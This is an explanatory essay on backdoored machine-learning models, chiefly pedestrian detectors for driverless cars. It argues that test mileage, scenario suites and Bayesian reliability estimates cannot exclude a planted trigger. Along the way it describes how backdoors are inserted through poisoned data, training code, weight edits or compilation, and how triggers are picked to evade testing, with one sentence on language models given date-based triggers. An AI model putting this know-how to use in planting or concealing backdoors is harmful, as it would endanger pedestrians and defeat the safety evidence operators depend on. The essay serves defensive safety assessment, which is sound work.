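# Why Testing and Verification Cannot Rule Out Dormant Backdoors in Learned Components

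## Learned components, backdoors and the evidence in a safety case

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on image-recognition networks in 2017. Backdoors matter most where lives depend on a model, such as one that detects pedestrians for a driverless car, because the people responsible for such a system have to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough to use. Engineers call this argument a safety case.

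A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. During training, a program gives the network examples labelled with the right answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows. A conventional part has a written functional specification that a reviewer can check it against. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is the set of training examples. That set always has gaps, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan that a vehicle might meet, so safety depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly between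 the examples. Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately makes that assumption false for some inputs.

### The stop-sign experiment of 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first account of the problem. In its scenario, a buyer outsources the training of a network and accepts the result if its accuracy on privately held images reaches a target. A dishonest supplier wants to pass that check and still control the network later. The supplier could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the buyer has specified the network's structure and would notice the addition. The supplier therefore has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs.

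Planting the backdoor turned out to be easy. The researchers took 8,612 images of US road signs, grouped into stop, speed limit and warning signs, and copied some of the training images with a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, pasted onto the sign. For the main attack, they labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits and trained the network on the original and altered images together. They did this with three different pictures.

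| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the picture read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb as trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower as trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower trigger scored slightly better on clean signs than the network without a backdoor. The network with the bomb trigger did worse on speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might have become suspicious after comparing it with a version without a backdoor, but buyers don't normally have one. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

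In this experiment the sticker is the trigger. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, which here is to give the wrong label. The backdoor is dormant the rest of the time, although the network runs the same arithmetic on every image. Gu and colleagues compared the network's activity on images with and without the sticker, and found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the sticker was present and did not affect the label on other images. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

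A trigger can be a sticker, a phrase or date for a language model, or a combination of conditions. It must be rare in normal operation, or the payload would activate often and make users suspicious. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a page from the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, describes another kind of trigger, which exists naturally but is present only when the attacker wants it to be. Its example is a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

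### Accidental faults and adversarial examples

An accidental fault can look much like a backdoor from the outside. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system is liable to misclassify a dog in the snow, and a person could recognise the cue. But nobody chose the cue or chooses when it appears, so how often the fault occurs depends on how often dogs happen to be in snow.

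That rate is part of what reliability engineers call the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in normal use. Testers can estimate it by sampling those inputs. But a backdoor activates when someone chooses to present the trigger, and no amount of sampling normal use can predict that choice.

The line between planted backdoors and accidental flaws is less clear in the laboratory. IARPA's TrojAI programme researched backdoors, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans. These are shortcuts that a network picks up from its data without anyone planting them, and an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted ones. False alarms were also a persistent problem. Detectors flagged networks that were merely inaccurate, because a network that consistently misreads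 one category of input looks much like one that has been backdoored.

With an adversarial example, an attacker does choose when to cause the error, but nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker finds a change to the input that an honestly trained network gets wrong, and so can exploit only weaknesses the network already has. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), a study of attacks on object detectors, notes that a printed adversarial patch usually depends on the particular model, can look odd to a bystander, and loses much of its effect when the wearer moves or the camera angle changes. Someone planting a backdoor picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be an ordinary object.

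Preventing adversarial examples would not necessarily prevent backdoors. Gu and colleagues argue that neural networks are meant to recognise some property of an input and treat that input specially, which is all a backdoor requires. The two are still hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, because a patch that makes a network fail could be an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. Reese and colleagues report that their test teams trained their sample models to resist adversarial examples partly to keep the two distinguishable.

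### Where a backdoor can get in

The stop-sign attack poisoned the training data. An outsider can do this without access to the developer's computers, because large datasets come from the open web. Reese and colleagues describe one scheme in which an attacker buys an expired web domain that still hosts part of a public dataset and swaps in altered files. They cite successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the data. They doubt that anyone can check every sample in a modern training set, so a model trained in-house may still contain a backdoor.

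An attacker can also tamper with the training code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, includes an attacker who alters the source code of the learning algorithm, for instance its random number generator or a third-party library. Training uses random numbers to set the starting values of the weights, among other things, and a reviewer who reads the data and the code line by line may never think to check how those numbers are generated. The taxonomy describes a "Dropout Attack", which manipulates the random choice of which units to ignore at each training step and so damages the model's performance on classes that the attacker selects. That attack has no trigger, so strictly it isn't a backdoor, but it shows that an attacker who controls the randomness has some control over the trained model.

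Someone with access to the finished weights can insert a backdoor by editing them directly, without interfering in training. Even if the weights are clean, a backdoor can be added when the compiler translates the model into a form that runs on the vehicle's hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) inserted backdoors during compilation, after every check on data and training was over. They found that some of these backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where they are inserted.

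When a company buys a model from a supplier, other people control all of these routes. Even an honest supplier may pass on a backdoor, because many suppliers adapt a model that another party pretrained, and a backdoor in that model can survive the adaptation.

The buyer's access to the model determines what they can look for. With black-box access, a tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read the model's architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues, who define these terms for attackers, also include knowledge of the training data in white-box access, but a buyer's tester often has the weights without the data. White-box access is much stronger, but the weights are a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test in a stated class can distinguish the backdoored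 model from an honestly trained one much better than guessing.

### What a safety case is made of

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A standard safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses less than a specified fraction of pedestrians". Evidence establishes facts relevant to the claim. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim, and is the part people most often leave out.

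*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in a safety case into seven families. For a vehicle's pedestrian detector, empirical evidence would include scores on test images, and operational data would be the record of miles driven. Formal methods supply mathematical proofs about the network's outputs. Mechanistic evidence comes from examining the network's internals, and comparative evidence from measuring the detector against another detector or a human driver. The other two families are model-based evidence, such as simulation, and expert judgement.

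In a mature industry, testing supplies only part of the evidence for safety. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that firing birds at its engines is one step among many. Testing is harder to supplement for a learned component. There is no written specification to verify against, and the National Academies observe that formal methods for certifying robustness cover only narrow classes of attack and don't scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. A safety case for a learned component therefore depends most on tests, which a dormant backdoor is designed to pass.

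### An invented example: the fleet and the printed pattern

Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless vehicles and has bought its pedestrian detector from a supplier. Somebody may have trained the detector to miss pedestrians whenever a certain printed pattern is in view. The company, the detector and the numbers that follow are invented.

- The chance that the detector has this backdoor, before anyone tests it, is 1 in 1,000.
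- The chance that the pattern turns up by accident is 10⁻¹² per mile, or one in a million million.
- If somebody uses the backdoor, they show the pattern once per 10,000 miles of the fleet's driving.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a backdoored detector misses a pedestrian every time the pattern appears.

The attack is realistic. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from object detectors, lists "object disappearance" among the known kinds of attack, and TrojAI's testers built detectors that missed a single zebra carrying a patch but found the rest of the herd. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) made trigger-carrying objects vanish about 97 to 98% of the time in three standard detectors, on a widely used collection of everyday photographs. On a scale of 0 to 100, ordinary performance fell by about one point in two of the detectors and by six in the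 third (from 50.4 to 44.4). A buyer who knew what score to expect could notice the six-point loss. The attack also requires control of the training process, which a supplier has, because poisoned data alone gave Dunnett and colleagues unreliable results.

The 1 in 1,000 figure has no such support. Reese and colleagues report that trying TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, so there is no track record for estimating a frequency. The figure is a placeholder for whatever doubt a careful buyer can't dismiss.

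If the fleet drives 100 million miles a year and nobody is using the backdoor, it should meet the trigger pattern about once in 10,000 years. If somebody is using the backdoor, the same fleet, with the same detector and on the same roads, will meet the pattern about 10,000 times in one year, which is 100 million times as often.

With the fleet in mind, it is easier to pull apart three claims that people often run together.

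The claim that a system rarely fails in normal use describes its failure rate under the operational profile. This claim can be true of a backdoored detector, because the backdoor adds only 10⁻¹² failures per mile in normal use. But that failure rate is no longer a useful guide once somebody starts putting up posters that trigger the backdoor.

When a test finds no backdoor, the strength of that result as evidence about the component depends on the tester's access, the kinds of trigger the test could have found, and how often it misses one. Reese and colleagues state that false negatives are always possible. They also built triggers that tint the whole image, as a photo filter does, because many detection methods assumed that a trigger would be a compact patch. A clean result from a scanner that looks for patches is therefore weak evidence that a component has no tint trigger.

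"There is no backdoor" is a claim about every input the camera could deliver. A single bad input can refute it, but passing tests can't prove it unless something ties the untested inputs to the tested ones. We assume the company starts out 99.9% sure that the claim is true. A passed test can raise that figure only if a backdoored detector would have been more likely to fail it. Over a year of driving in which the trigger pattern never appears, a backdoored detector behaves the same as a clean one, so the doubt stays at 1 in 1,000. Even proof that there is no backdoor would not make the fleet safe, since a detector without one can still miss people in fog.

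## Statistical testing: what failure-free miles and scenarios show about a chosen trigger

The simplest evidence that a driverless vehicle is safe is a long record of driving without an accident. Statisticians can use such a record to calculate an upper limit on how often the vehicle fails. The limit is valid even if the vehicle has a backdoor, but only for the kind of driving in the record.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

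Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the chance of passing them all is about 37% for 100 tests and just under 5% for 299. A tester who sees 299 passes therefore has good reason to think p is below 1 in 100.

In general, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Engineers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would complete n trials without failing at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below p may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

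Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. With p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the rule requires 3/p, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers takes far longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart.

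| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Aviation met the same obstacle much earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait would still be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave the rule of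 thumb that, with no other evidence, software that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

All of these limits concern accidental faults. Testing falls short of the highest reliability targets even when nobody has tampered with anything.

### Why the limit does not carry over to an attack

The derivation treats p as a constant, which holds only while the system and its surroundings stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this point. Strigini wrote that Kalra and Paddock begin their argument by "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used", which for a car includes the environment and the pattern of driving.

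In the earlier example of the invented fleet, we can count every missed pedestrian as a failure. The fleet has a 0.03% chance of meeting the printed pattern by accident in 270 million miles. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the fleet would have to drive 3 trillion miles, roughly what all Americans drive in a year. Yet somebody who knows the pattern can cause the failure on the first attempt.

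If the fleet completes 275 million miles without missing a pedestrian, the company can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 1.09 pedestrians per 100 million miles of normal driving. But a backdoored detector misses pedestrians at about 9,000 times that rate if somebody shows the pattern every 10,000 miles.

This is because p is an average over the operational profile, with each scene weighted by how often it occurs, and an attacker changes those weights. To get a limit for driving under attack, the company must multiply the old limit by the largest factor by which the attack makes any scene more common. For the fleet, that factor is 100 million, which gives a limit of 1.09 failures per mile. A probability can't exceed 1, so the company has learned nothing about driving under attack.

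Bringing the converted limit back down to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ with more driving would take 2.75 × 10¹⁶ failure-free miles, or about 9,000 years of all the driving in the United States. A real company also wouldn't know the factor it needs to calculate that mileage.

If the company could sample driving under attack directly, and the pattern appeared once per 10,000 miles, it would need only 30,000 miles for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A tester who knew the pattern could trigger the failure with one printed poster, but the company's testers don't know the pattern.

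### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, publishes the largest record of this kind. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best-known result. Its cars did crash during those miles, so Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. They were also in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate.

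Chance is not a plausible explanation for differences of that size. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles, and Waymo has more miles and a much larger improvement. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's headline comparison groups them with serious injuries, and 271 million miles would fall just short of the minimum for deaths even if nobody had died.

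So the figures are good evidence that the cars avoid ordinary crashes on the streets where they drive. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the low crash rate on city streets was not evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

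The system also changes. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told *Fortune* that Waymo keeps altering its software and vehicles, so a car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. This again concerns Strigini's assumption, and it matters a good deal for backdoors because any update to a model is a new opportunity to plant one.

By the 3/p rule, any scene that occurs more often than about once in 90 million miles has at least a 95% chance of having occurred already in 271 million miles. If such a scene reliably made the cars hit people, the record would probably contain a crash, and an investigator might trace the cause. Backdoors with common triggers are therefore unlikely in any fleet with a long and well-examined record. Backdoors with rarer triggers could still be present, and an attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger.

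Waymo makes the claim that its system is safe enough in a safety case, before it releases a version. It doesn't base that claim on the crash figures, and uses the mileage after release to check that the process worked.

### Testing by scenario

Engineers can build rare scenes in simulation or on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur. They often work from a catalogue of attributes. If a catalogue has 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is raining, whether a bus is standing at the kerb and whether the pedestrian carries an umbrella, it allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different scenes. Running all of them is feasible in simulation but not on a track.

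Combination testing, also called t-way testing, gets much of the benefit from far fewer scenes. The tester picks a small number t and builds a set of scenes in which every choice of t attributes appears with every pattern of yes and no. For t = 3, there are 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and eight patterns for each, so the set must cover 9,120 combinations. Each scene sets all 20 attributes, so it covers 1,140 of them. Choosing the scenes by tossing a coin for each attribute works well. The last column of the table gives the number of coin-toss scenes that gives at least a 98% chance of covering every combination, and a carefully designed set can be smaller.

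| Attributes in combination (t) | Combinations to cover | Coin-toss scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 760 | 38 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 100 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 240 |
| 6 | 2,480,640 | 1,200 |

Suppose the detector has a backdoor that makes it miss pedestrians whenever it is raining, a bus is at the kerb and the pedestrian has an umbrella. A complete 3-way set contains at least one scene with all three conditions, and every scene includes a pedestrian, so the tester sees the detector fail. Unlike mileage, the same set finds every trigger made of up to three listed attributes, however rarely they occur together on real roads. If the attacker adds a fourth condition, such as darkness, the 3-way set may miss the trigger, and the tester needs a 4-way set.

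The guarantee covers only the attributes in the catalogue. None of the 20 is "the printed pattern is in view", so the detector could pass all 1,048,576 scenes with the backdoor intact. Adding an entry for "a poster is in view" wouldn't help unless the tester's poster happened to carry the right pattern. An 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares can be filled in about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways, and a simulator testing a million per second would need nearly 600,000 years to try them all. A network will often respond to patterns that merely resemble its trigger, which shortens the search, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't tell by how much. An entry can also be too general. A catalogue that lists umbrellas will miss a backdoor that responds only to umbrellas with a certain logo.

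The tester also can't apply the 3/p rule to passes from a scenario suite, because the rule requires random draws from the operational profile. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare image test sets to quota sampling, in which pollsters fill fixed numbers of places for each age group or region with whomever they can find. The results may be wrong about anything the quotas leave out. Adding more quotas doesn't fix this, since the images within each category still aren't a random selection. They cite a conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so no list of attributes will come near to describing them all. They accept that random sampling is sometimes possible when a process generates the images, such as a hospital taking X-rays all year. A fleet's ordinary driving is such a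 process, so testers can estimate a failure rate from mileage but not from a scenario suite, although the suite is better at finding rare combinations of known conditions.

In a safety case, the possibility of an unlisted trigger is a reason to doubt the argument that a detector has no backdoor, but it is not evidence that the detector has one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in argument templates written for Britain's defence research laboratory, distinguish evidence that a claim is false from grounds for doubting the argument behind it, and they name insufficient test coverage as one source of doubt. If a trigger is missing from the tests, the detector could pass every scene and still have a backdoor.

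### Everyday objects as triggers

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for ordinary objects that could serve as triggers. "Natural" here describes the object, and someone still has to plant the backdoor. TrojAI's researchers use "natural trojans" differently, for shortcuts that arise by accident.

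Researchers treated each collection of photographs as a network of objects. They linked two objects if they appeared in the same photograph and weighted the link by the number of such photographs. An object with many strong links is a promising trigger. They then chose a group of objects that often appear with the trigger but seldom with each other, so that the model wouldn't learn to respond to something other than the trigger. In Open Images, jeans could act as a trigger for a group that included skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. To plant the backdoor, an attacker only has to change the labels on photographs that contain both the trigger and an object from the group, leaving the images unchanged. The resulting models behaved like ones trained on photographs that researchers had staged.

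The method favours common objects, because the attacker needs plenty of photographs to relabel. For a driverless car, a trigger like jeans would be far too common to stay hidden. These counts also come from a collection of photographs, so they don't measure how often an object appears per mile of road.

An attacker can avoid the conflict by combining common objects. If three objects each appear once in 10,000 miles, independently of one another, all three appear in the same mile about once in 10¹² miles. That is as rare as the fleet's printed pattern, but a person could carry all three objects to a kerb. The scenario catalogue is most likely to find this kind of trigger, since a 3-way set would find it if all three objects were on the list.

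### Triggers that depend on the date

A backdoor triggered by a date needs nobody at the roadside to activate it. If a model behaves normally until a certain day and fails from then on, the backdoor cannot activate during any mile driven before that day. A billion clean miles from that period are therefore no better than ten as evidence of how the model will behave afterward. The 3/p rule doesn't apply across the change, because p itself changes. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the chance of failure varies with time, a tester has to put the system into the state it would be in at each moment of interest and test it there separately. They considered this even less practical than testing a system with a constant failure rate.

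The failures also stop being independent when the trigger is a date, because it reaches the whole fleet at midnight, whereas a printed pattern affects only the vehicles that pass it. The hypothetical fleet drives about 274,000 miles a day, or more than 11,000 an hour, and it would drive all of them with detectors that miss pedestrians. A company that relies on noticing the first few failures and then recalling its vehicles would have very little time to act.

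A date trigger works only if the date reaches the model. A detector that receives only camera images has no clock, and an engineer can confirm this by checking its inputs. This check takes little effort and rules out most date triggers for that component. It is less useful for a planning system that receives timestamps, or for a language model that is given the date in its instructions or can infer it from the news it reads. Researchers have trained language models with triggers based on both stated dates and dates inferred from news.

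When a model does receive the date, testers can set the clock forward. If the payload stays on once it starts, one batch of tests with the clock set to the last day of the vehicle's service life covers every possible starting date. If the payload lasts only one day, testers have to run a batch for each day. That means about 3,650 batches for a ten-year life, which is still manageable in simulation. A company could also keep a few test vehicles running with their clocks a month ahead of the fleet's.

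Simulating the date helps less when the model has another source for it. A vehicle may get the time from satellite signals as well as from its own clock, and a tester who changes only one will miss the backdoor. A language model might detect that the simulated date doesn't fit the documents it is given. An attacker can also make the trigger require both a date and a printed pattern, so the tester has to guess the pattern again for each date.

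### The reply that a trigger which never occurs does no harm

A reliability engineer might object that a backdoor does no harm if its trigger never appears, and that if the trigger appears once in 10,000 years, the company should spend its money on more common hazards such as fog. This reasoning is right for accidental faults. A detector that fails by accident in one odd scene per 10¹² miles is excellent, and nobody should delay its release because of that scene.

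The reply can also hold for planted faults when nobody can present the trigger. For example, a sorting robot in a locked warehouse, whose cameras see only the company's own parcels, may have a backdoor that no outsider can reach. The company then has to use evidence about its locks, staff and deliveries to argue that the trigger stays out, and that argument can be strong.

Anyone can hold up a poster of the pattern on a public road. Deliberate use makes the fleet's pattern 100 million times as common, so it should cause more harm than accidental encounters do unless the probability that anyone uses it in a given year is below 1 in 100 million. No number of miles driven can show that the probability is that low, because it depends on who knows the pattern, what they want and whether they have told anyone else. The argument that nobody is likely to use the trigger fails for a date trigger,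 because the date will come whether or not anyone is still interested in the attack.

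## Bayesian reliability claims when a planted fault cannot be excluded

To estimate the probability that a detector is safe, a company has to start from what it believed before the test, which a mileage calculation leaves out. In Bayesian inference, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior. A test with no failures shifts probability from high failure rates to low ones.

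The difficulty is choosing the prior. Nobody can justify a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the distribution's shape. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way around this, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

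### Finding the worst prior

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Before any road testing, their assessor is 90% confident that the car causes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for American drivers in 2013. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

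Infinitely many priors fit those two beliefs. The most pessimistic one after a clean run puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the other 10% just above 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the human rate that the assessor hopes to beat. The 10% goes there because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose by driving it.

Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and p for the limit the assessor wants to claim. After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is below p is at least

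θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ at 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Reaching those odds takes 69 million clean miles, compared with 275 million under the 3/p rule. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. No amount of driving supports a limit below ε, since the stated beliefs give no reason to think the car is better than its goal.

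A single death raises the required mileage about 21 times. By the formula, about 186 million miles without a death would support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. With one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles. The worst-case prior now gives a good car a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which makes a death almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

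The savings therefore depend on the 90% prior. It might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, but in 2019 the researchers said that justifying strong enough priors was still an unsolved problem. The calculation also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the hypothetical fleet's detector could contain one and still count as good by meeting the goal in normal driving.

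### New versions, new conditions and incomplete logs

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to a car that receives a major update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

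The worst prior here includes the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one falls just short. Miles driven by the old version can't count against that possibility, and a very long clean record makes it more probable. A backdoor planted in an update is a change of this kind, and the new version's miles are unlikely to expose it either.

A change of season raises a similar problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged vehicle moving from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario helped less. They left software updates to future work.

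The level of detail in the log matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. As long as the monitor never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish these two failures is as useful to the assessor as one that does. After one failure, an assessor who ignores its type may regain confidence through further failure-free operation, even when no amount of it would restore the confidence of an assessor who started with the same beliefs but took the type into account.

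The method is therefore conservative only relative to the assessor's evidence and statistical model. A model with a single failure rate for normal driving does not account for the person holding up the poster, so even its worst-case failure rate can be far too low for an attack.

### Claims of fault-freeness

Software can be so simple that an assessor has good reason to think it contains no faults. If it has none, its failure probability is exactly zero. In the formula above, this sets ε to 0, which removes the obstacle to claiming very small failure rates. An assessor who is 96% sure that a system is fault-free is at least 96% sure that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ or any other positive limit.

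Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, used such beliefs to predict how long a system will keep running safely. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the system is fault-free, then after any clean run the chance of going five times as long without a mishap is at least 94%. The worst case is a faulty system that fails rarely enough to have survived so far but often enough to fail soon. Without such a prior, the usual rule of thumb gives only an even chance of lasting as long again.

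They think a high probability of fault-freeness is plausible for a simple device in a controlled setting, such as one that brakes when a laser scanner detects a fixed obstacle, but not for a car's control system on public roads. For the car, an assessor might instead argue for "effective fault-freeness", a failure probability so low that it makes no practical difference over the period in question.

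If a backdoor is possible, a failure-free run still makes ordinary faults less probable, but it supports only the claim that the system is either fault-free or backdoored.

### Adding the backdoor to the calculation

Let b be the probability, before testing, that the detector has a backdoor, and q the chance per mile that the trigger appears by accident. Assume for now that the backdoored detector has no other faults. It completes n clean miles with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Let L be the chance that a detector without a backdoor completes them. It is below 1 because such a detector may have ordinary faults. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean run is

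b(1 − q)ⁿ / [b(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − b)L].

For the fleet, b is 1 in 1,000 and q is 10⁻¹². Over 270 million miles, (1 − q)ⁿ is 0.99973, so a backdoored detector is almost certain to pass. If L is 0.9, the numerator is 0.00099973 and the denominator is 0.90010. The clean miles therefore raise the probability of a backdoor slightly, from 1 to 1.11 in 1,000, because they rule out some of the possibilities in which the detector has no backdoor.

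If the company is 90% sure that a detector without a backdoor is also free of ordinary faults, L can't drop below 0.9 however far the fleet drives, so the probability of a backdoor can't rise above 1.11 in 1,000. The result may differ if the backdoored detector also has ordinary faults.

| Backdoored detector in ordinary driving | Its chance of a clean run | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
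|---|---|---|
| No ordinary faults | 0.9997 | 1.11 in 1,000 |
| Same ordinary faults as a clean detector | 0.8998 | 1.00 in 1,000 |
| Half as likely to pass as a clean detector | 0.45 | 0.50 in 1,000 |

Driving is evidence against a backdoor only if planting the backdoor made the detector noticeably worse at its normal job. In one experiment, planting a backdoor lowered an object detector's accuracy by six points, but a careful attacker would try to avoid such a loss, so a conservative assessor should use the top row.

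Good test results can increase suspicion even when there is no attacker. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model an assessor who doubts that successive tests are independent. If the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a long enough run of successes eventually reduces it. In a related calculation, Salako and Muhammad explain that such a run may come from a bad system in a long spell of easy conditions. For a backdoored fleet, those conditions last until someone presents the trigger pattern.

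### The failure rate to expect under attack

If the detector has the backdoor and somebody shows the pattern once per 10,000 miles, it fails at least 10⁻⁴ times per mile. The company doesn't know whether the backdoor is there, so it has to multiply that rate by b, or 10⁻³, which gives an expected failure rate under attack of at least 10⁻⁷ per mile. That is about nine times the limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ that the 3/p rule gives for ordinary failures after the same 270 million clean miles. Over a year of the fleet's driving, the expected number of missed pedestrians is about ten from the attack, compared with about one at the limit for ordinary failures. The average of ten reflects a small chance of about 10,000 misses if the backdoor is present, and none from this cause if it is absent.

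A claim made with 95% confidence can hide this risk completely, because it allows a 5% chance of being wrong and a 0.1% chance of a backdoor fits within that 5%. The company could truthfully report 95% confidence in a low failure rate under attack even if the expected rate was far above the reported limit. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that the worst prior for a confidence limit is not the worst prior for an expected failure rate, so an assessor who reuses one for the other will be too optimistic.

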